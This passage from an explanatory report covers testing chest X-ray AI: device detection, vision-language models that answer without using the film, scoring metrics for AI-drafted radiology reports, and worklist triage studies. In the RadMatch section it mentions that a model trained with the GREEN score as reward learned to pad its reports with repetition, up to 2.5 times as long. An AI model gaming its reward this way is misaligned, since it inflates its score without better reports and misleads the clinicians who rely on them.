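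CARE-X first lists the devices it detects, then classifies each one's placement as normal or abnormal, so it never checks a device it left off the list. It also marks the whole film as abnormal if any device is misplaced, so a breathing tube in a bronchus and a slightly short central line produce the same flag. Ranjit and colleagues found that CheXOne reported tubes or devices on every film in the Indian set, including the 178 that had none.

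### Models that answer without using the image

A vision-language model can also answer a question about a film without using the image. When asked whether a film shows fluid around the lung, it can rely on how often the answer was yes in its training data. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions and eight openly available systems. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier that received only the film.

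The researchers kept each question the same and changed the film:

1. They swapped in another patient's film with the same correct answer. A model that reads films should keep its answer.
2. They swapped in a film with the opposite answer. The model should now change its answer.
3. They blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding, and in a separate run an equally large area elsewhere.
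4. They removed the film, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed after each swap. A perfect reader would score 0% and 100%.

| System | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image classifier) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
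| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. The other four models used the film, but when a change in the film made a previously correct answer wrong, they still gave that answer roughly half the time.

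Ordinary accuracy scores did not show any of this. One of the text-only models, which received no images, scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the vision-language models. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present. A vendor's test that contains only positive films would also give such a model a high score.

Gemma-4-26B and RAD-DINO followed the swapped film less often when the X-ray beam entered from the front, as it does at the bedside. The mix of findings differed between the two kinds of film, so the projection may not be the cause. The models were no more confident when their answer depended on the marked area, so a hospital cannot filter out guesses by setting a confidence threshold. On a separate balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

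Commercial models may do better, and a buyer can check by swapping the films, which requires no access to the software's internals and no new labels.

### A minimum test plan

The number of positive films decides how much a test can show. The table assumes that the software finds 90% of the cases.

| Films with the finding | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Consecutive films needed if 1 in 200 shows it |
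|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 2,000 |
| 30 | 74–97% | 6,000 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 20,000 |
| 200 | 85–93% | 40,000 |

The Portuguese unit described earlier took 2,312 chest films in eighteen months. If an emergent finding appeared in one of every 200 films, about 12 of the unit's films would show it. Few hospitals can therefore test AI on an emergent finding with consecutive films alone, so the plan below uses two samples.

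1. List the emergent findings on the local scale and mark those for which the product gives a separate, named output. Any finding without one needs another safeguard, whatever the test shows.

2. Search several years of reports for positive films, and aim for at least 50, preferably 100, for each emergent finding. Add cases that a CT scan found within a few hours of the film, because a search of reports alone leaves out everything the radiologists missed.

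3. Take a separate sample of at least 1,000 consecutive bedside films, including the abnormal and badly exposed ones. Use it to measure specificity and, with the hospital's report counts over a longer period, local prevalence. Combine these with the sensitivity from the second step to predict how many alerts the ward will receive each day and how many will be right.

4. Fix the thresholds before the test, on other films.

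5. Score the subgroups separately. For pneumothorax these are films with and without a drain, air at the top and at the base of the lung, and large and small leaks. For breathing tubes, separate the tips within 1 cm of the carina from the rest. The table above applies to each subgroup, so 100 pneumothoraces of which 75 have drains leave only 25 untreated ones, too few for a firm answer.

6. For a vision-language model, repeat the questions with swapped films and count how often the answers follow the new film.

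7. Write down the lowest acceptable sensitivity for each emergent finding before seeing any results, and compare it with the bottom of the confidence interval. A hospital that requires 80% for free abdominal air would have to reject CARE-X's 24 out of 27, or find more positive films and test it again.

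## Scoring the errors in AI-written reports

A hospital can test a classifier one finding at a time, but a draft report contains many statements, and some mistakes matter far more than others. Developers usually use a program to compare the draft with a radiologist's report (the reference) on the same film and score their agreement as a single number. In intensive care, a draft that misses a tension pneumothorax should always score worse than one that misses an old rib fracture, but many scoring programs do not guarantee this.

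### Why shared words and error counts mislead

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures how many of the draft's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the draft has "there is a focal lesion" and the reference has "there is no focal lesion". Four of the five words match, but the sentences contradict each other.

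*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on 400 pairs of reports. Half the pairs differed by an error that could change treatment, such as a 3 cm mass reported as 8 cm. The other half differed harmlessly, such as "behind the heart" instead of "retrocardiac". BLEU gave the dangerous versions an average of 78 out of 100 and the harmless ones 42. The gap was wider because the researchers kept more matching text around the dangerous errors, but real drafts also often have one wrong sentence in a report that otherwise matches.

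An alternative is to count the errors in each report. Suppose three AI models each draft a report on a film that shows a tension pneumothorax on the left, a breathing tube in the right main bronchus, edema in both lungs, a thin strip of collapse at the right base and an old rib fracture.

| Draft | Mistakes | Number of errors | Sum of grades | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses the tension pneumothorax | 1 | 4 | 4 |
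| B | Leaves out the rib fracture, puts the collapse on the wrong side, calls the edema lopsided, and calls the heart "stable" with no earlier film | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | Misses the tension pneumothorax and the misplaced tube | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Draft A has the fewest errors, but the patient could die if a doctor relied on it. Draft B has the most, and none of them would change the patient's care.

GREEN, a widely used score from 2024, uses a language model to separate clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. That would rank draft B above draft A, but GREEN still counts a missed nodule and a missed tension pneumothorax as one significant error each. On the 400 pairs, the average GREEN score was almost the same for the dangerous versions (74) and the harmless versions (75).

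### FineRadScore

The last two columns of the table use the grades from FineRadScore, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024. It works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in the study) receives the draft, the reference and five examples of radiologists' corrections.
2. The model lists the fewest line-by-line changes that would bring the draft into agreement with the reference. It can delete, rewrite or insert a line.
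3. It grades each change on the intensive-care scale and explains why the change is needed.
4. The grades become numbers: 0 for no error, 1 for not actionable, 2 for actionable non-urgent, 3 for urgent and 4 for emergent.

Huang and colleagues compared the model's grades with radiologists' grades on two sets of reports. One was the 60-film set by Tian and colleagues, and the other was a new set covering 100 studies of only 14 patients. An AI model wrote the findings for each study, GPT-4 summarized them, and two radiologists, one still in training, corrected both.

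The researchers compared the model's worst grade for each report with the radiologist's. On average, the two differed by about 0.84 of a class on the new set and 0.62 on the older one. Most grades matched or were one class apart, but the average does not show how often the model graded an emergent error as urgent.

The test was also easier than real use because the reference was the radiologist's corrected copy of the same draft, so most of the wording was identical. In a hospital, the reference would be a report that a radiologist wrote independently. When the researchers compared drafts with paraphrases that had the same meaning, GPT-4 still made 0.75 corrections per report and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5. The models graded most of these as not actionable, at one point each. Added together, these points would give an error-free draft nearly the same score as a missed tension pneumothorax.

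When a report misses a finding, the radiologist corrects it by inserting a line. On the new set, Claude 3 Opus inserted a line in 94% of the reports where the radiologist had done so, and GPT-4 in 69%. GPT-4 often added the missing finding by rewriting an existing line instead, so the 69% probably understates its performance.

Huang and colleagues total the grades in two ways. Summing them gives drafts A and B the same score, because four trivial errors at one point each add up to the same score as one emergent error. Using only the worst grade separates A from B, but it gives A and C the same score because it ignores the number of errors, although C misses two emergencies. A hospital could avoid both problems by ranking drafts first by their number of emergent errors, then by urgent errors, and so on down the scale.

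The sum of the grades is still useful for estimating how much work a draft creates, because a radiologist has to correct every wrong line. The worst grade is a better guide to how dangerous the draft is.

### CRIMSON

CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues published in March 2026, gives each finding a weight and divides the result by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists only the abnormal findings in the AI-written and reference reports. It also takes the patient's age and the reason for the film into account.

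| CRIMSON's class | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent (emergent on the intensive-care scale) | Tension pneumothorax | 1.0 |
| Actionable non-urgent | Consolidation, nodule, moderate effusion | 0.5 |
| Not actionable | Well-placed tube or line | 0.25 |
| Expected or benign | Wear in an older patient's spine | 0 |

The score is

(C − F) / W,

where W is the total weight of the reference's findings, C is the credit for findings that appear in both reports, and F is the total weight of the findings that the draft invented. A finding with weight w earns full credit if the draft describes it correctly. If the draft gets a detail wrong that could change treatment, such as the side of the chest, the credit falls to

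w × w / (w + 0.5),

and each further mistake of this kind adds another 0.5 to the bottom line.

A perfect draft scores 1. A draft that reports an abnormal film as normal scores 0, because a radiologist could have started from a normal template instead. If the invented findings (F) outweigh the credit (C), the score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C. This score can approach −1 but never reach it.

Baharoon and colleagues tested the CRIMSON score in three ways. One test used ReXVal, a public set of 50 films, each with four candidate reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CRIMSON's tau was between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on which of the four candidates was scored. GREEN's was between 0.62 and 0.70, and it did better than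 CRIMSON on two of the four. On this test, the weights made little difference to the final score.

ReXVal is a weak test of severity weighting, because its radiologists only marked errors as significant or insignificant. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, also point out that ReXVal's candidates are real reports on other patients rather than AI drafts, and that longer candidates tend to contain more errors (tau 0.55). A metric can therefore score well partly by tracking length. When they compared only reports on the same film, CRIMSON ordered 77% of the pairs correctly, GREEN 74% and BLEU 45%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

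The second test, RadJudge, has 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank several drafts. CRIMSON got all 30 right, and no other metric got more than 10. But CRIMSON's developers wrote the cases to test principles they had built into it, such as giving no credit for normal findings, so it was likely to do well.

The third, RadPref, is the most convincing because it measures what radiologists prefer. Three radiologists rated both drafts in each of 100 pairs from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON matched their preferences more closely than any other score tested.

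### A worked score

A reference report might list a tension pneumothorax (weight 1.0), a consolidation (0.5) and a well-placed breathing tube (0.25), for a total weight of 1.75. A draft that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.43. A draft that misses only the consolidation scores 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71, so the more serious error correctly gets the lower score in this example.

If the patient also has a correctly placed feeding tube, central line and chest drain, and both reports mention all three, each device adds 0.25 to the credit and to the total.

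| Draft | One device | Four devices |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misses the breathing tube | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Puts the tension pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Misses the consolidation | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Misses the tension pneumothorax | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Complete, but invents a second emergent finding | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Calls the film normal | 0 | 0 |

The score for the draft that misses the tension pneumothorax rises from 0.43 to 0.60 only because the patient has more tubes. With eight well-placed devices it would be 0.71, the same score as a draft that misses the consolidation in a patient with one device. This matters most in intensive care, where the sickest patients have the most devices.

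The third row is more worrying because a draft that puts a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side scores better than one that misses a consolidation, even though it could lead a doctor to push a needle into the healthy side of the chest. CRIMSON scores them this way on the grounds that a partly correct finding still directs the radiologist to the problem. That is sensible when a radiologist checks the draft against the film, but not when ward staff act on the draft first.

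CRIMSON also gives an invented emergent finding the same penalty as a missed one. Earlier examples assumed that a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a hospital that agrees would need different weights.

Baharoon and colleagues' results suggest a partial remedy. They also summed the weights of the errors without dividing by the total weight of the findings, and this sum agreed with the ReXVal radiologists better than the final score did (tau 0.77 to 0.80). A missed tension pneumothorax adds 1.0 to the sum however many devices the patient has, but two missed consolidations together still add the same amount.

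### Count missed emergent findings separately

Averaging scores over many films makes missed emergencies even harder to see. Suppose one system writes perfect reports on 980 of 1,000 films but misses a tension pneumothorax on each of the other 20, scoring 0.43 on those. Its average is 0.99. A second system finds all 20 but leaves out minor details and scores 0.95 on every film. A buyer comparing averages would choose the first system, even though it missed every tension pneumothorax.

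The average therefore needs a second figure beside it, a pass/fail count of missed emergent findings. A draft fails if any of these is true of an emergent finding in the reference:

- The draft leaves it out or denies it.
- The draft puts it on the wrong side or in the wrong organ.
- The draft describes it so mildly that a reader, or software sorting the drafts, would put it in a lower class.

A draft report that misses even one emergent finding fails, however good the rest of it is. The hospital should report the number of misses alongside the total number of emergent findings, since a system that misses none of 20 could still have a true miss rate of about 16%. It should count invented emergent findings separately because they cause a different kind of harm.

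*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records every finding in the reference report and the AI draft, and sorts each into one of four classes adapted from the American College of Radiology. It reports the share of the reference's critical and urgent findings that the draft conveyed without a major error. If the reference states a critical finding firmly and the draft hedges it, the program counts the draft as wrong. That is strict, but in triage "possible pneumothorax" and "tension pneumothorax" can lead to different responses. A hospital using the program would still need to separate the critical findings from the urgent ones, or missed pneumonias would dominate the count.

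RadMatch counts errors and gives no points for correct findings, so making a report longer cannot raise its score. Corbière and colleagues cite a case in which developers used GREEN to reward a model during training, and the model's reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. CRIMSON would be open to a milder version of this problem, since a model could learn to list every correctly placed tube.

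### Tests by other researchers

Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested several scoring methods on two newer collections in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*. RadEval has 148 chest films with expert error counts, and RaTE-Eval covers nine types of imaging with expert ratings. The figures are ranges of Kendall's tau across the three language models used as judges.

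| Score | RadEval (chest films) | RaTE-Eval (many scan types) |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.29–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| CRIMSON | 0.20–0.26 | 0.22–0.30 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17–0.38 | 0.14–0.21 |

These values are far below those that the CRIMSON and FineRadScore papers reported on ReXVal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CRIMSON, which was designed only for chest films and used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, in its own paper. But CRIMSON also did worse than GREEN on the chest films, with the same judging models. The expert error counts in RadEval do not grade urgency, so the result does not show whether CRIMSON is better at recognizing emergencies.

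Bologna and colleagues also planted one to three errors of a single type in correct reports. The judges detected most of the invented findings but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. Missed findings are the most important errors in triage, so a hospital should remove emergencies from its own test reports and check that the judge detects each omission.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) used the 400 pairs from ReEvalMed to test whether the judges can tell dangerous errors from harmless wording. It evaluated existing scores and eight language models that were given only instructions to find the differences and label each one significant or insignificant.

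| Judge | Dangerous errors caught | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions | 91.5% | 84.0% |

The results in the first four rows look slightly better than they should, because Lu and colleagues chose each score's cut-off on the same pairs they used to evaluate it. Even so, a general-purpose model with good instructions did better than both specialized scores.

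Most of the eight models caught nearly all the dangerous errors but also flagged harmless changes, which would mean extra checking for a hospital. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous error and the rest differ from the reference only in wording. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 would flag about 583 drafts and catch nearly all 20 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 175 and catch 18.

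Having the model first list the differences and then grade them did not help reliably. GPT-5.1 became more tolerant of harmless changes (69.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much less so (51.0%). A hospital should therefore test the exact model and instructions it plans to use. It should also check what the labels mean, because Lu and colleagues use "critical" for reports that contradict themselves, regardless of how soon the patient needs treatment.

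### A proposal from a developer

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, which the company Harrison.ai published about its own model in July 2026, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) propose a six-part score called C6. The parts are coverage (whether the draft includes every finding), correctness (whether its findings are real), comprehensiveness (whether it gives enough detail to act on), care (how dangerous its errors are), coherence, and conformity to the hospital's style. The total is a weighted sum of the six scores. The care score would penalize a missed pneumothorax more than a harmless omission, and a hospital could give care and coverage more weight for emergency work.

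Separate scores would help a buyer see why a draft did badly. But the combined score would have the same weakness as CRIMSON's. If care carried 40% of the weight, a draft that scored 0 for care and did well on everything else could still reach nearly 0.6. Mall and colleagues describe C6 as future work and give no test results. They wrongly call explicit severity weighting "absent from existing metrics"; FineRadScore and CRIMSON both have it.

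### When the reference is wrong

All scores that compare a draft with a reference treat the reference as correct. Suppose the radiologist missed the tension pneumothorax and reported only the consolidation and the breathing tube. A draft that also omits the pneumothorax gets a perfect CRIMSON score of 1.00. A draft that reports it earns 0.75 for the two matching findings and loses 1.0 for an "invented" one, for a final score of −0.20. CRIMSON would score a blank normal template higher than this draft, which could save the patient.

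This could happen often on bedside films, because radiologists reading them miss many of the pneumothoraces that CT shows. For emergent findings, the reference should therefore come from a CT scan or a second radiologist where possible.

The reference's style also affects the score. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) describes how the same draft can score differently against two references that state identical findings. This could happen in the worked example if one radiologist lists four devices and another mentions only the breathing tube. The draft that misses the tension pneumothorax scores 0.60 against the longer report but at most 0.43 against the shorter one, where any extra devices it lists may count as invented findings.

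Schwartz and colleagues score drafts without a reference report. Their score, RadRef, has a vision-language model examine the film for each of 69 findings. It asks the model both whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, so a model that always answers yes gives a probability of 50%, which has little influence on the score. RadRef then compares the draft's statements with these probabilities. On ReXVal, it ranked 70% of same-film pairs correctly by missed findings, about as well as CRIMSON (69%). Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists check an AI-written and a radiologist-written report for each of 100 other studies. When RadRef ranked reports on the same film by missed findings, it agreed with the radiologists at a tau of 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the two radiologists.

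RadRef's score is only as good as the model examining the film. RadRef uses a version of MedGemma, and the MedGemma model in the Indian cardiac unit missed all 27 cases of free abdominal air. If the model that writes the drafts and the model that checks them miss the same faint signs, the drafts will still score well. RadRef is better suited to picking out drafts for a radiologist to check than to approving them.

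### Scores do not measure harm

CRIMSON's weights are not based on patient outcomes. It weights a tension pneumothorax at 1.0 and a consolidation at 0.5, so missing the first counts as twice as bad, but doctors treating a ventilated patient would probably put the ratio much higher. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists rating the safety of the same AI-generated reports agreed on only 55% of them (kappa 0.30). Bologna and colleagues advise against using automatic scores to certify report-writing systems for clinical use.

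The harm also depends on what the radiologist does with the AI's draft, but its CRIMSON score is 0.43 either way. If the radiologist looks at the film and adds the missing tension pneumothorax, the omission does not harm the patient. If the radiologist signs the draft quickly and misses the pneumothorax, the patient may not get a drain. In the Aachen study, the average time per film with a prefilled form was 25 seconds.

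## Ordering the reading list

A radiologist reads one film at a time, so a patient with an emergent finding waits until every film ahead of theirs has been read, no matter how accurate the software or the draft report is.

For example, a radiologist might start work with thirty intensive-care films on the reading list. Each film takes 4 minutes to read, so the list takes two hours. Twenty-seven are abnormal, and two of those show an emergent finding. A film in position n waits 4 × (n − 1) minutes.

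| Order | Where the emergent films can be | Their average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Anywhere from 1st to 30th | 58 minutes |
| Abnormal films first | Anywhere from 1st to 27th | 52 minutes |
| Emergent films first | 1st and 2nd | 2 minutes |

Perfect software saves these two patients 56 minutes each if it recognizes emergent findings, but 6 minutes each if it only separates normal films from abnormal ones.

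The thirty waits add up to 1,740 minutes in each of these orders, so triage can only move waiting time from one patient to another. Reading the emergent films first makes the other 28 patients wait 4 minutes longer on average, which hardly matters to someone with a lung nodule. Reading the abnormal films first makes the three patients with normal films wait 112 minutes on average and divides the time saved among the other 27, most of whom do not need it.

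### What a missed film costs

If the software flags three other films and misses an emergent one, the missed film can be anywhere from 4th to 30th on the list. It waits 64 minutes on average, 6 minutes longer than without the software. Each flagged film adds 2 minutes to the average wait, half its reading time, because it would otherwise have been ahead of the missed film half the time.

False flags also delay the emergent films that the software finds, because the radiologist reads all flagged films in order of arrival. The last column of the table is based on an assumed detection rate of 90% for emergent findings.

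| Other films flagged | Wait if the emergent film is flagged | Wait if it is missed | Average at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 58 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 78 | 26 |
| 20 | 40 | 98 | 46 |
| 29 | 58 | 116 | 64 |

With k for the number of other films flagged, the average wait of an emergent film is

2k + 58 × (1 − sensitivity).

This is shorter than 58 minutes as long as the software flags a larger share of emergent films than of other films. That standard is very low, since software that flags 20 of the 29 other films still meets it. But a patient whose film the software misses waits 98 minutes.

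The software always misses findings it cannot report. If a product detects only pneumothorax and flags ten films, a patient whose breathing tube is in the right main bronchus waits 78 minutes on average.

### The Hamburg simulation

Films keep arriving while the radiologist reads, so on a real list newer films can repeatedly overtake a missed one. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated such a list in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They timed 1,408 examinations over two weeks and had a radiologist label 600 films to measure how common each finding was. A virtual radiologist then read about a million films over 11,000 simulated days.

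Two radiologists ranked eight findings by urgency, and an image classifier set each film's place on the reading list. The table gives the average and the longest time from film to report, in minutes. "Perfect AI" refers to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

| Finding, most urgent first | Order of arrival | AI order | AI order with a waiting cap | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 / 890 | 36 / 1,178 | 39 / 979 | 30 / 320 |
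| Congestion | 81 / 916 | 45 / 2,018 | 48 / 1,357 | 35 / 510 |
| Pleural effusion | 81 / 932 | 55 / 2,144 | 53 / 1,357 | 45 / 1,016 |
| Infiltrate (a patch that may be pneumonia) | 80 / 916 | 59 / 2,144 | 58 / 1,279 | 50 / 1,110 |
| Atelectasis | 80 / 906 | 62 / 1,958 | 61 / 1,357 | 51 / 1,361 |
| Enlarged heart | 81 / 932 | 63 / 1,698 | 61 / 1,357 | 52 / 1,332 |
| Mass | 81 / 902 | 64 / 1,556 | 63 / 1,320 | 53 / 1,301 |
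| Foreign object | 80 / 930 | 81 / 2,093 | 80 / 1,357 | 81 / 2,053 |
| Normal film | 80 / 940 | 114 / 2,093 | 114 / 1,412 | 132 / 2,087 |

The average time for a pneumothorax fell by more than half, and a perfect classifier would have cut only another 5 minutes. The remaining half hour is twice the 15-minute limit suggested earlier for emergent findings. Reordering the list can't remove most of it, because the simulated radiologist also takes breaks, answers the phone and changes shifts.

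The longest time for a pneumothorax rose by almost five hours because the classifier missed 18% of pneumothoraces. Raising its sensitivity to 95% did not help, because this also raised false flags from 5% to 20% of films without a pneumothorax. The average time was then 37 minutes and the longest 1,293 minutes. The thirty-film formula gives much the same result, with average waits of 15 minutes at the first setting and 16 at the second. The longest time is an unreliable measure because it depends on one film out of roughly 38,000 with a pneumothorax. A hospital would learn more from the time within which it reports 99% of emergent films.

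The waiting cap limits the delay for films that the classifier pushes back. Once a film has waited longer than the cap, it gets the highest priority. The cap added about 3 minutes to the average time for pneumothorax patients and took more than three hours off the longest time. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it brought the longest time for a pneumothorax back to the current standard, but that time was still 89 minutes longer than when films were read in order of arrival. For congestion, the longest time was more than seven hours longer.

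The lowest rank, "foreign object", gained nothing on average, and its longest time more than doubled without the cap. The paper does not define the term. The radiologist found a foreign object on 49.7% of the films, and in a hospital with mostly inpatients these must be largely tubes, lines and pacemakers. The label does not record the object's position, so a film showing only a breathing tube in the right main bronchus would rank below a mass, although the paper's introduction lists misplaced catheters among the findings that need immediate action. The ranking omits free air in the abdomen.

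The simulation is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, since newer classifiers cover more findings. It also used the classifier's accuracy on a collection of mostly outpatient films, and Baltruschat and colleagues expect the classifier to do worse on their own hospital's patients.

### Priority helps only when films are waiting

If a radiologist reads each film as it arrives, AI triage has no queue to reorder. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how the benefit of triage grows as the radiologist gets busier. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to AI triage for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

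Their model depends mainly on traffic intensity, the share of the radiologist's time that the arriving films take up. With T for the reading time and ρ for the traffic intensity, the average wait in order of arrival is

T × ρ / (1 − ρ).

If the radiologist stops reading an unflagged film whenever a flagged one arrives, flagged films wait only for one another. The same formula then gives their wait, with ρ calculated from the flagged films alone. The table applies the simplest version of the model to one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per film. In this example, one film in ten shows the target finding, and the software has 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

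| Traffic intensity | Wait in order of arrival | Wait of a film with the finding, using triage | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 8 | 82 |

According to the paper's text, the software saves about 2 minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.3 and "about an hour" at 0.8. The second figure cannot be right, because a film waits only 40 minutes without the software. The paper's summary chart gives 36 minutes instead.

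The time saved per emergent film depends little on how common the finding is. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, the saving is 37 minutes if 1% of films show the finding and 33 minutes if 30% do. At 1%, only about 8% of flags are correct, but so few films are flagged that a flagged film hardly waits. Far fewer patients benefit at 1%, though, so a hospital should multiply the minutes saved by the number of emergent films it expects. Flagging every film or none saves no time, and adding a second radiologist reduces the saving.

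Sorting films into normal and abnormal helps more in the model than it did in the thirty-film list. With nine films in ten abnormal and a traffic intensity of 0.8, reading abnormal films first would cut an emergent film's wait from 40 minutes to 26. A correct emergent flag would cut it to less than one minute.

The model assumes that films arrive at random, but intensive-care units often take their routine films in one morning round, which creates a queue even on a quiet day. The thirty-film list therefore describes the morning better than the model, which applies to the rest of the day.

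### Several flags on one list

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several products on the same list. In its brain-scan examples, one product looks for a blocked artery and another for one type of bleeding, but no product looks for a second, also urgent, type of bleeding. Patients with the first two conditions waited less than they would have without AI, while patients with the second type of bleeding waited substantially longer.

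They also compared reading all flagged films in order of arrival with ranking the flags by urgency. Ranking saved more time for the most urgent condition and slightly less for the next one, and made no difference for the condition that no product detects. No hospital data have yet confirmed the version with several products.

The thirty-film list shows the same trade-off. Suppose six films show an urgent finding, such as a new pneumonia, in addition to the two emergent ones. If the software puts all eight in one group, the average wait is 14 minutes. If it puts the emergent films first, they wait 2 minutes on average and the urgent ones wait 18. The patients with pneumonia wait 4 minutes longer, against a limit of several hours.

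### Hospitals that measured report times

The largest trial found faster reports but no benefit to patients. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 93,326 chest films that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software flagged abnormal films for immediate reporting. On the other days it did not change the reading order, but the people reading the films could still see its findings.

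| Median | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Time to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Time to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Time to start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and cancer stage did not differ. Woznitza and colleagues advise against reordering the list for these patients. Saving 13 hours made no difference when patients then waited days or weeks for a scan. In the team's earlier study, radiographers reported films immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

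The trial's patients were outpatients with possible cancer, so it cannot show what happens to a ventilated patient with a pneumothorax, for whom an hour's delay matters far more.

The closest evidence for intensive care comes from Cleveland, where some mobile X-ray machines had pneumothorax software and others did not. *Real World Performance of a PACS Integrated Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* (Bera, 2022) gives the first results, presented at a conference, and AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* describes the published version. Diagnostic Imaging adds the published figures for films ordered "STAT" (at once). The table gives the median time to the report, in minutes, for films with a pneumothorax.

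| Films | Conference version, without and with AI | Published version, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 260 and 104 | 186 and 100 |
| Ordered as STAT | 202 and 44 | 92 and 65 |

The time saved fell from 156 minutes to 86 between the two versions, and for STAT films from 158 to 27. Even the published saving is uncertain because the study was not randomized. Hospital staff used the machines without AI in the emergency department and on ordinary wards as well as in intensive care, so the two groups of patients differed.

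The conference version also compared only the pneumothoraces that the software flagged with all those on the other machines. The software missed about 40% of pneumothoraces, though only about 11% of the moderate and large ones, and a missed film is not read any sooner. Bera's figures imply that roughly 1,700 of the 12,728 films in the AI group, or 13%, showed a pneumothorax. The Amsterdam unit found unexpected air on only one film in 175, so many of the Cleveland flags were probably for air that the ward was already treating.

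The clearest gain came at night. From 5 p.m. to 8 a.m., the trainee on call read routine films only if the ward or the software had marked them as urgent, so a flag could add a film to the night list. This helps more than moving a film up a list someone is already reading. The software brought forward 107 routine films with a moderate or large pneumothorax, many of which would otherwise have waited for the day shift.

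In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest films in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same films again with software that sorted the films into four priority levels and helped write the reports. For films at the top level, the median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19.

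Sorting cannot explain most of that fall, because the time for normal films, which the software put last, also dropped from 672 minutes to 64. The report tool cut the median time per film from 2 minutes to about half a minute, and the first session was live routine work while the second used saved films. The effect of sorting is easier to see within the second session, where top-level films were finished 45 minutes before normal ones. Only 28 films were at the top level, and only 5 of the 1,054 came from intensive care.

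The review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes a smaller experiment by Nam and colleagues in which the difference between the classes is clearer. Sorting cut the time to report from 56 minutes to 11 for critical films, and from 35 to 31 for urgent ones. As in the thirty-film list, most of the gain went to the small class at the front of the queue.

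Other results are mixed. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomized emergency-department trial in which AI help with reading chest films made no significant difference to efficiency. In a Dallas study of head scans, described by Health Imaging, pop-up notices had no effect on waiting times, but reordering the list cut them from 15.75 minutes to 12.01. A hospital should therefore check whether a product reorders the reading list or only flags films.

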